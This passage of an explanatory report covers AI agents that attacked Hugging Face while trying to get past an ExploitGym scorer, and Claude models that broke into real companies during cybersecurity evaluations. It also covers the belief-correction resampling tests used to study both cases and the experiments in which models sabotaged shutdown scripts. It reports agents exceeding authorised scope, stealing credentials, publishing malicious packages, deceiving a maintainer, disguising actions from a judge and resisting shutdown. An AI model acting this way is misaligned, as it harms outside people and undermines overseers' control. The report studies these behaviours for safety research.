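The successor to PHASEONE10841 hoped, more ambitiously, that Hugging Face's systems might be involved in running ExploitGym's target programs. If they were, agents that controlled those systems could swap in the easier versions they had built. The successor thought the two systems were probably separate, but it sent agents to look for a connection. They found nothing, and the successor seems to have lost interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may instead have run out of budget. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why some agents believed in the connection or whether they had good reason to.

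Agents had already tried to swap the targets through Artifactory. They stored altered copies there and hoped that a target would load one when it restarted. Wijk and colleagues thought the plan might have been completely unfounded, because the targets might never have loaded from that store, but OpenAI concluded that a newly created or restarted target could have loaded an altered copy. It found no evidence that this had happened. Either way, the plan was unnecessary, because the agents had correct flags to submit.

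The plan made the agents very interested in resets. Agents' computing environments occasionally crashed and returned to an earlier state, and one agent reported that a reset had also revived its target. Others began trying to predict or cause resets. Early on, agents attributed resets to memory shortages, but they abandoned this theory after reports of resets when memory was not short. After a wave of resets, another agent decided that they were periodic and told the team working on altered targets to prepare for the next wave, but the predicted wave did not arrive. Later, an agent wrongly inferred a regular interval from the gap between two large waves and persuaded others to hurry their experiments.

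The reset theories were poor, but they didn't last, because their predictions could be checked within hours. Agents eventually set up automatic monitoring to record when resets happened. The belief in the judge was never tested in this way.

That belief led some agents to sacrifice their own runs. Experiments on the targets or the scorer could make an agent fail its task, so the coordinators looked for volunteers with little to lose, such as agents that were poisoned or had little budget left. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it would lose no scoring value by going ahead, because it was poisoned, and that the information would save hundreds of others. Another agent, with a very large budget left, hesitated to end its run early but agreed after others urged it on: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

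If utility meant passing the task, the agent's utility was not near zero, because it could pass as long as it could submit the generated flag. Its sacrifice also didn't help the others in the way it supposed, because they could pass too. Many of these agents were willing to give up their own success for their peers, but their false belief made the sacrifice pointless by their peers' standards as well as their own.

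### Why the belief lasted

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it never learned whether it had passed and could not return to the board to tell anyone. If an agent submitted a generated flag and got full marks, the others could not have known. Wijk and colleagues did not closely examine what agents submitted when their budgets ran out, so some may have passed by submitting a generated flag.

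Newcomers learned about the judge from the board, as PHASEONE10841's notes show most clearly. An inference from a published paper had become a two-word description of the scorer, and readers could not tell from it whether anyone had seen the scorer behave that way. They could easily have mistaken repetition for confirmation. PHASEONE10841 made a related error about the board itself when it thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, without fully realising that its own post had inspired them.

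The theory of poisoning also made the belief harder to correct. Agents sometimes warned new arrivals not to look at the generated flag for their task, so that the newcomers would keep their chance of an honest-looking pass. But submitting that flag was the only way to pass.

The agents did try to get evidence about the scorer. One, called 49903, realised that an agent could leave a script behind to report to the board when the scorer ran. Early attempts produced false alarms, because agents set off their own scripts. A few later attempts succeeded, but they usually showed only that some program had read the flag. On July 11, after a dozen or more agents had offered suggestions and files, one attempt revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The scripts could not show whether a judge also read transcripts, because such a judge would presumably run somewhere else after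 the flag check.

By the end of its own run, 49903 had prepared a more ambitious experiment that would also have tested a new way of cheating. It weighed the risks and benefits in its chain of thought. It was more than 90% confident in the method for generating flags, so the new technique could help only in the remaining cases, which it put at less than 5%. It put the risk of ruining its own task at perhaps more than 20%. It also noted that the new technique would not satisfy a strict judge anyway. It decided against the experiment and deleted its script minutes before submitting.

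The agent decided carefully, attaching probabilities to its beliefs, comparing them with the risk and choosing the safer course. But it only estimated whether its flag was correct, and took for granted what a strict judge would do. If 49903 then submitted the generated flag, it probably passed without learning that the check did not exist.

Other agents may have waited too long to submit. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process unexpectedly ended the runs before the agents could submit, though they did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. Many of these agents had been able to generate a correct flag for a day or more. If they never submitted it, they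 failed because they kept looking for a safer way to pass. Because the runs were cut off, nobody knows whether their methods would have fooled a real judge.

### Skilled execution, poor judgement

The agents made these mistakes even though they were competent. OpenAI reported that they went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to having administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They found previously unknown flaws in commercial software and combined stolen credentials with access to several outside services. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents on the board adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who had sent a message.

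The agents could also manage shared work sensibly, even though the target replacement they were working on was unnecessary. In one case, an altered target disappeared from the store and the agent responsible for it did not answer. Another agent had a copy but was reluctant to break the team's rule that only one agent should make changes. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then restored the file.

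OpenAI, referring to the agents collectively as a single attacker, wrote that they "successfully completed its objectives". That is a fair description of the break-in, but Wijk and colleagues found that, during the period they studied, the agents never achieved its purpose, which was to find a general way to get past the scorer. The agents could tell from a server's response whether they had gained access to it, but they had no comparable signal for whether that access brought them closer to passing.

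Impossible tasks and long budgets made this worse. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning capacity were more likely to join the message board, and that over time agents often turned to methods further outside the rules. Persistence is useful on a hard problem that has a solution, but here it let agents spend days elaborating a plan based on a premise they could not check.

### Agents that knew the attack was wrong

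The false belief explains what the agents hoped to gain from the attack but does not excuse it, because they knew they did not have permission. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to search between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood this, and found strong evidence that they often did. They saw no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

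Neither of that agent's reasons makes the attack permissible. The first may have been true, but an agent given an impossible task should report failure rather than break into another company. The second shows how the board influenced agents' conduct as well as their beliefs. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly.

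A few agents set limits on what they would do. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third found that it could send email from a compromised system and considered asking a dataset's owner for access, but first asked the board for consent. A colleague vetoed the message as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent obeyed. According to the agent's notes, the veto came from 38148C, apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and devised the first successful attack.

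These cases suggest that the agents could recognise an ethical problem and act on it, but rarely did so when it would have meant giving up the attack. They were even less likely to seek help. Across all the transcripts, the classifiers found only three to six real examples of agents considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents tried. Some thought reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it and did not look for one.

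The agents avoided seeing their own flags, warned others to do the same and gave up runs that they thought were already lost, all of which fits their stated belief in the judge. Their chains of thought fit it less well. The agents worked hard to disguise their actions from the judge but wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, which a judge with the full transcript could also have read. Wijk and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that the agents might have learned from training that scorers do not look at reasoning, or might have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

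Restarting the agents from the morning of July 11 and telling them that the scorer checks only the flag could show how much of the attack depended on their belief in a judge that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues could not run this belief-correction test on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

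## The Claude intrusions: mistaken belief or convenient excuse

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic changed its explanation of why Claude models had broken into real companies. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three cases in which a model working on a capture-the-flag exercise reached the open internet and attacked systems there. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic thought the models had therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

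Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) replaced that judgement on September 9, after Anthropic had studied the transcripts more closely, questioned the models and rerun them from edited records. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way that justified carrying on. In its August post, Anthropic had also partly blamed the set-up, since a model wrongly told that it has no internet access may doubt that what it finds there is real.

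A belief-correction test can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a convenient excuse, because a model that acted on a mistaken belief should stop once that belief is corrected.

### What the models did

Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, all on exercises from one outside partner. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

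Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that most concerns Anthropic. Its task was to hack a fictional company, and it chose to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency. It eventually found an email provider that didn't require a phone number, and it published the package more than 1,300 actions after choosing the plan. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

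An internal research model of similar ability lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then assumed neighbouring machines were targets belonging to other competitors. It broke into one company's systems before it recognised that the company was real and stopped.

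In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew was real but thought the exercise covered. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

The attacks by Opus 4.7 and the research model were futile, because neither flag was on the systems they broke into. Mythos 5's plan may have been sound, since a document in the exercise indicated that someone at the fictional company would install the package, and Anthropic thought publishing it was plausibly the intended solution. So the main question about Mythos 5 is whether it was mistaken about whom it would hurt.

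### How a belief-correction test works

Anthropic still had the models and the transcripts, so it could run the kind of test that Wijk and colleagues could not run on OpenAI's agents. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a point in the recorded run, usually just before a harmful action.
2. Change what the model has in front of it at that point. The experimenter can edit the latest tool result so that it contains signs of a real system, or write the opening of the model's next thought.
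3. Restart the model from that point many times. For runs of several steps, another Claude model makes up the tool results, so nothing reaches a real system.
4. Have a model acting as a grader count how often the harmful action occurs, and compare this with restarts from the unedited record.

Rerunning a model from a recorded point is called resampling. Resampling after an edit tests the role of a belief only if the edit changes that belief, so the experimenter also has to check for a change, such as in what the model writes or how it answers a question. If the belief changes and the action stops, the action probably depended on the belief. If the model now writes that the target may be real but still attacks, either the attack did not depend on the belief or the model's words do not reliably show what it believes.

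Anthropic noted that the method's invented tool results may be unrealistic. It also noted that the record before the restart still contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, which the model may simply continue. For these reasons, comparing the results of two edits gives better evidence than any single percentage.

The main results for the three models were as follows.

| Model | Change to the record | Restarts in which it carried on |
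|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| | Signs of a real system | About 45% |
| | One line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| | Company made to look fictional | 100% |
| | Inserted thought that the target was real | 0% |
| | Inserted thought that it was simulated | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
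| | Record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| | Notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

### Mythos 5: more doubt, same action

The first two rows for Mythos 5 come from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the share of restarts in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed near 45%. At an earlier point, when the model was still exploring, it acted outside its sandbox in between about 74% and 89% of restarts, whether Anthropic added signs of reality, added signs of a simulation or changed nothing.

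A model that comes to think its target may be real should expect its actions to do more harm (*H* in the earlier rule). If it still acts just as often, either the weight *w* it gives harm is very small or its written doubts did not reflect a real change in *H*.

The third row makes a *w* of zero unlikely. When one line of a tool result stated that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never went on to publish the package by its original route, though in 22% of these restarts it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. Whether the target was real therefore affected its decision to some extent, but it apparently needed only a little remaining ambiguity to proceed.

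That third row has another possible explanation. Real servers do not normally announce that they are not replicas, so the model may have taken the line as a message from the organisers that the host was off limits. In that case, the result shows that Mythos 5 obeys a clear prohibition and is weaker evidence about its beliefs.

### The research model: the conclusion mattered, the evidence hardly did

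In July, Anthropic found the research model's behaviour somewhat encouraging. It was the newest of the three models and the only one that stopped by itself, which was "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", though Anthropic warned against concluding much from three cases. Anthropic later resampled the run, restarting the model from the point where it had recognised a real company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of restarts, so the good outcome in the original run may have been luck.

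Whether the model stopped depended on what it concluded about its target. It always stopped when its reasoning began with an inserted statement that the company was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening it stopped in 14% of restarts, so inserting text in itself accounts for little of the difference.

These inserted thoughts show that the model's action followed from its conclusion, but not how the model reached that conclusion, because the experimenter supplied it. When the evidence was left unchanged, the model seldom reached it. Anthropic also replayed the earlier period in which the model had investigated whether the internet was real, and 75% of the time the model concluded that it was in a simulation.

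Anthropic then replayed this period with only unambiguous evidence that the targets were real. The model read the evidence correctly and never tried to attack them, but in every run it began to search for other targets that might be simulated. Correcting its belief therefore prevented this attack, but the model could still make the same mistake about another target. It was more willing to give up when Anthropic offered it an explicit way to end the task without penalty, so it was probably not determined to attack in all circumstances.

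### Opus 4.7: a mistake about permission

Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real, so a registration record showing an established business did not correct any belief it held. The relevant belief was that the company had agreed to take part. When asked follow-up questions, the model said in 89% of its answers that it was dealing with a real operating company and in 75% that it had authorisation. Its most common explanation was that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company.

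With a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, the model acted on the target in 23% of restarts, down from 69%. Nearly all of the remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages. The share of restarts in which the model changed the system, tried to get around its login or ran scans fell from 21% to 2%. A more forceful note in the user's turn stopped all contact. Of the three models, Opus 4.7 best fits the description of an agent that took harmful action based on a false belief and stopped when someone corrected that belief.

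The model had little excuse for the belief, however. It questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of restarts. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model always conceded that the authorisation did not. It already had the information it needed, and used it once asked. This is closer to carelessness than to motivated reasoning, although Anthropic called it reckless because the model knew the system was real.

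### Did the models read the evidence honestly?

The strongest sign of bias comes from the fresh-copy test. Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each tool result in isolation from Mythos 5's run, and those instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly described incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not raise the question in 27%.

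The same comparison for the research model gave 66% for the separate instances and 31% for the original run, counting only the period when the model was investigating the question. The research model called another 24% of the evidence ambiguous. The two models' results are not directly comparable, since Mythos 5 hardly investigated the question.

A model that weighed the evidence honestly could still produce part of this gap. The separate instances did not have the rest of the record, including the statement that there was no internet access. Exercises of this kind often contain realistic details, as Anthropic pointed out in July, so a model with good reason to expect a simulation should not abandon that view just because one web page looks genuine.

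But that defence weakens as evidence accumulates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts out 99% sure of a simulation and that each sign it meets is twice as likely on the real internet. After *n* independent signs, the odds in favour of a simulation are

99 / 2ⁿ

After one sign, the model is still 98% sure that it is not on the real internet. After seven, the odds are 99 to 128, so the real internet is more likely. Mythos 5 took well over a thousand actions, which gave it many chances to notice such signs.

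A model can avoid this result by supposing that the simulation copies the internet perfectly. Every sign is then equally likely whether the internet is real or simulated, so no evidence counts against the simulation. The research model adopted a theory of this kind. Mythos 5 did something similar with individual pieces of evidence. When real security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Its original reasons for believing in a simulation were also poor. According to Anthropic's July report, it did not recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for its connections, and it thought a 2026 system date proved it was in a simulation.

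The timing of the model's doubts is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package. Over the same period, the model was getting more evidence that the systems were real, because it was dealing with real email providers, a real payment page and real bot protection.

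This pattern suggests that the model's commitment to its plan was shaping its belief. Anthropic suspects momentum, in which a model's own recent activity outweighs other considerations. It suspects this partly because reminders about scope also became less effective within a few steps. Such momentum would bias the model toward beliefs that let the task continue, even if it had no wish to be deceived.

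### Follow-up questions and internal activity

Anthropic also gives evidence on whether Mythos 5 was sincere. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%), but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

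When the model did admit some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It had received no new evidence about the target between the two answers, but the question had made the higher figure awkward.

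The research model admitted more. Anthropic asked it a leading question, suggesting that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality. The model agreed at least in part every time, and fully in 60% of answers, but language models often agree with criticism. It is more telling that 28% of the answers also changed the conclusion and said that the environment was real.

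In all such answers, the question may have created the thought it was meant to detect. Opus 4.7 probably worked out that it lacked permission only when someone asked, rather than concluding this during its attack and suppressing the conclusion.

Interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal activity, avoid that problem but have others. One Anthropic tool turns internal activity into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulated environment for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the tool's text indicated that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a given word. It found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text.

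The first tool also produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" for 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless. These descriptions may only restate the text, since the model was writing an argument that would let it continue. The descriptions can also include made-up details. Anthropic called the findings weakly suggestive and said it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

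For Mythos 5, "mistaken belief" and "convenient excuse" are both partly right. The simulation story affected its behaviour, since a flat denial of it stopped the original plan. But ordinary evidence could not meet the model's standard for rejecting the story, and the model defended it most firmly when someone asked it to act on its doubts. The evidence does not establish that the model secretly knew the story was false.

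### The model that tried to stop

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

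Between attempts, it kept working. It reached an outside organisation's machine, gained administrative access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of budget.

This model never called its environment a simulation. Of its thinking, 87% described the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise, and 1%, all at one point in the run, raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else. None of it raised the question of permission. When the model was questioned, 79% of its answers described the systems as built for the exercise and 21% as belonging to a real participant. Every answer stated that the model was authorised.

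Anthropic considered this incident less worrying than the others, mainly because the model had tried to stop. Anthropic has not run resampling tests on this transcript, so it is unknown how much the attack depended on the false belief. The case does show that an agent may do harm while pursuing a goal it has already judged unreachable. The model correctly believed that it could not complete its task, but it had no working way to act on that belief and spent the remaining time attacking strangers.

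### The British incident: no false statement about the internet

One possible explanation for the four incidents is that the test environments were bad. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than "four independent model failures". Anthropic also thinks none of the incidents would have happened in sealed environments.

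A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows that this explanation is incomplete. UK AISI's *Incident Report* described 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

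In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The institute's prompt was also at fault in some runs, because it led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. But UK AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

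The model called the maintainer a "persona", which again raised the question of whether it thought its victim was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the institute's own belief-correction test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Long runs exceed what a model can read at once, so the harness periodically replaces the record of the run with a summary. They restarted Mythos 5 from the summary written just before the attack and added facts to that summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

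When asked after about four such additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single unambiguous line stopped the original plan. The difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, immediately before the decision. The institute put its facts in a long summary, parts of which still described the attack as work in progress, and the model then had up to 50 turns to drift away from those facts.

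Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's answers and actions differ because its alignment training works better when it is answering a direct question than when it is working through a long, difficult task. Another possibility is that the model does not consider the harm unless someone asks. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The records include runs in which the agent failed to consider harm it could have recognized, and others in which it considered the harm and argued it away.

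The evidence for the second pattern was also clear. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models used to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude also keep such files. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite one. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so lack of ability does not explain them.

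These findings come from a second investigator, the institute, which was not entirely separate from Anthropic because the two shared findings as they worked. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently and is also receiving the institute's transcripts, but it does not appear to have published results yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's account of its risks for METR, but relies only on the company's own report.

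### Replications, and why they are hard to read

A handful of incidents cannot show how common the behaviour is, so both organisations built simulations. Anthropic gave models exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. It counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

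This environment was simulated, so a model that said so was right. In 76% of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. The newer models also did severe harm only when they said that the environment was simulated. These results fit two kinds of model equally well: one that would behave well if it knew its victims were real, and one that will find some reason to call its victims unreal whenever that suits the task. Only a case with real victims can distinguish the two, and the original incidents provide one for Mythos 5.

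The percentages are probably too high as well, because the AI that ran the simulations was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues got quite different figures for the newer models. They built 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The stricter measure may account for part of the difference. In both simulations, though, Mythos 5 behaved badly far more often than the newer Claude models.

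Those newer models may also seem improved only because they suspected that their conduct was being tested. A model with that suspicion has a reason to behave, whereas one that suspects a test of its hacking ability may attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of samples, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether they had measured better conduct or better recognition of tests.

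The models also gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, so its 60% may understate how often it was willing to attack.

### Possible origins in training

Anthropic searched its training runs for the source of the biased reasoning and did not find a single cause, but it did find milder versions of the reasoning. Classifiers flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that breaking a rule was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. If training had consistently rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more common.

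One group of episodes resembles the incidents more closely. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that the website or application was fake. Many of these tasks were faulty and could not be solved. The model responded by inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords or, in one case, buying a ticket with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway", which was true. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. That assumption would be reasonable during training but dangerous on a live network.

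Faulty training tasks may also have affected the models' willingness to do harm. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities for reward hacking. Anthropic admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings. To test the effect of such tasks, it trained a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. The experiment shows that bad training tasks can make a model willing to do harm, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic also believes it was a mistake to leave some early alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training.

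Biased reasoning cannot fully explain Mythos 5's record. In 12 scenarios designed to provoke such reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while most older Claude models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Yet in the capture-the-flag replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6. The two tests used different scenarios, and a more capable model can carry out plans that a weaker one cannot. Still, Opus 4.6 was at least as ready to reason its way to a convenient conclusion and much less likely to do serious harm, so Mythos 5 must also have differed in what it was willing or able to do.

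## Shutdown and blackmail experiments: confusion or self-preservation

A year before the attack on Hugging Face, some models in laboratory experiments sabotaged a shutdown script, and some blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement. Both results became standard examples of early scheming. But a model may resist shutdown for reasons other than self-preservation. It may be trying to finish its task, have misread its instructions, or believe that the shutdown is part of a puzzle. Most of the models involved are now out of date, so their exact rates are mainly of historical interest, but the dispute about how to interpret such behaviour continues.

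### Sabotaging a shutdown script

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer they controlled by typing commands. Partway through, the model saw a notice that the computer would shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs.

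In those first prompts, Palisade did not tell o3 to accept the shutdown. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run, but three OpenAI models sabotaged the script in some runs. Critics pointed out that the models now had two conflicting instructions, since they could not finish the problems on a computer that was off. Palisade then tried four clearer prompts. In the strongest, it wrote that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Sabotage became rarer but did not stop. Codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests although Palisade had told it to accept shutdown even if the task was unfinished.

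OpenAI does not show users its models' full reasoning, so Palisade could only ask the models to explain themselves afterwards. The models often said they had needed to finish the task. One claimed to have followed instructions to override the shutdown, when it had been instructed to do the opposite.

To look for a survival motive, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade told models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Resistance to shutdown rose substantially in every model tested. However, the researchers thought the models had probably recognised such an unrealistic warning as fiction.

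### The case for ambiguous instructions

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning they could read. They told the model to fetch problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that fetching another would shut down the machine. They counted a run as compliant only if the model fetched the next problem straight away, which it did in 7% of 1,000 runs. This measure is stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as failure, because it also counts fairly harmless reactions such as saving results.

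Telling Gemini in advance to allow the shutdown raised compliance to 84%. Whenever it still failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress. The researchers then told it that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others, and that complying meant continuing to fetch problems, because it had sometimes taken compliance to mean doing nothing. Compliance reached 100%, and the same wording ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

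Two variations tested for a survival motive more directly. In one, the prompt said that the shutdown would also wipe the model and that a newer one would replace it, and compliance stayed at 100%. In the other, the researchers used the original, unclarified instructions but requested the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. The second result is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because a model that valued survival for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after the test as during it.

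BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication using Palisade's code, found the same pattern with o4-mini. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) summarises a later Palisade paper that tested 13 models. In that paper, the three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs before Palisade told them to comply.

| Source | Model | Not told to allow shutdown | Told to allow it | Told that it has priority |
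|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, in Thorstad | o3 | 88–95% | 2% | – |
| Palisade, in Thorstad | GPT-5 | 88–95% | 0% | – |
| Palisade, in Thorstad | Grok 4 | 88–95% | 72% | 2% |
| Rajamanoharan and Nanda | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 16% | 0% |
| BlueDot | o4-mini | – | 15% | 0% |

The Gemini row counts all non-compliance, while the other rows count only sabotage. A zero is weaker evidence in a small experiment. If a model never resists in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 runs and no resistance, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

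Sabotaging the script let a model answer more problems, so the model was right about the effect of its action. If it was mistaken, it was about what the user wanted. Gemini's reasoning suggests that it was often unsure. In 33% of non-compliant runs without the advance instruction, its reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. With the instruction, far fewer runs were non-compliant, but 89% of those included this doubt.

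### What clear instructions do not settle

Palisade accepts that a drive to complete tasks explains much of the resistance, and says it never attributed the behaviour to a general will to survive. But it disputes that clear instructions always prevent it. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt said to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted the task, and that instruction is hard to call ambiguous. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own set-up and also found it less effective than theirs. They take this as further evidence that the test is too sensitive to small changes in wording to measure a survival drive.

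A clearer instruction may also work by putting more pressure on the model to obey, as the one-line correction may have done with Mythos 5. A model with a mild preference for staying on and a strong habit of obedience would produce the same results as a confused model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concede that a mild preference is possible.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's results that future systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, it was the only task tested, most of the resistance that remained after models were told to comply came from Grok 4, and better instructions reduced it further. Before models were told to comply, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, so the third reason applies only after that instruction.

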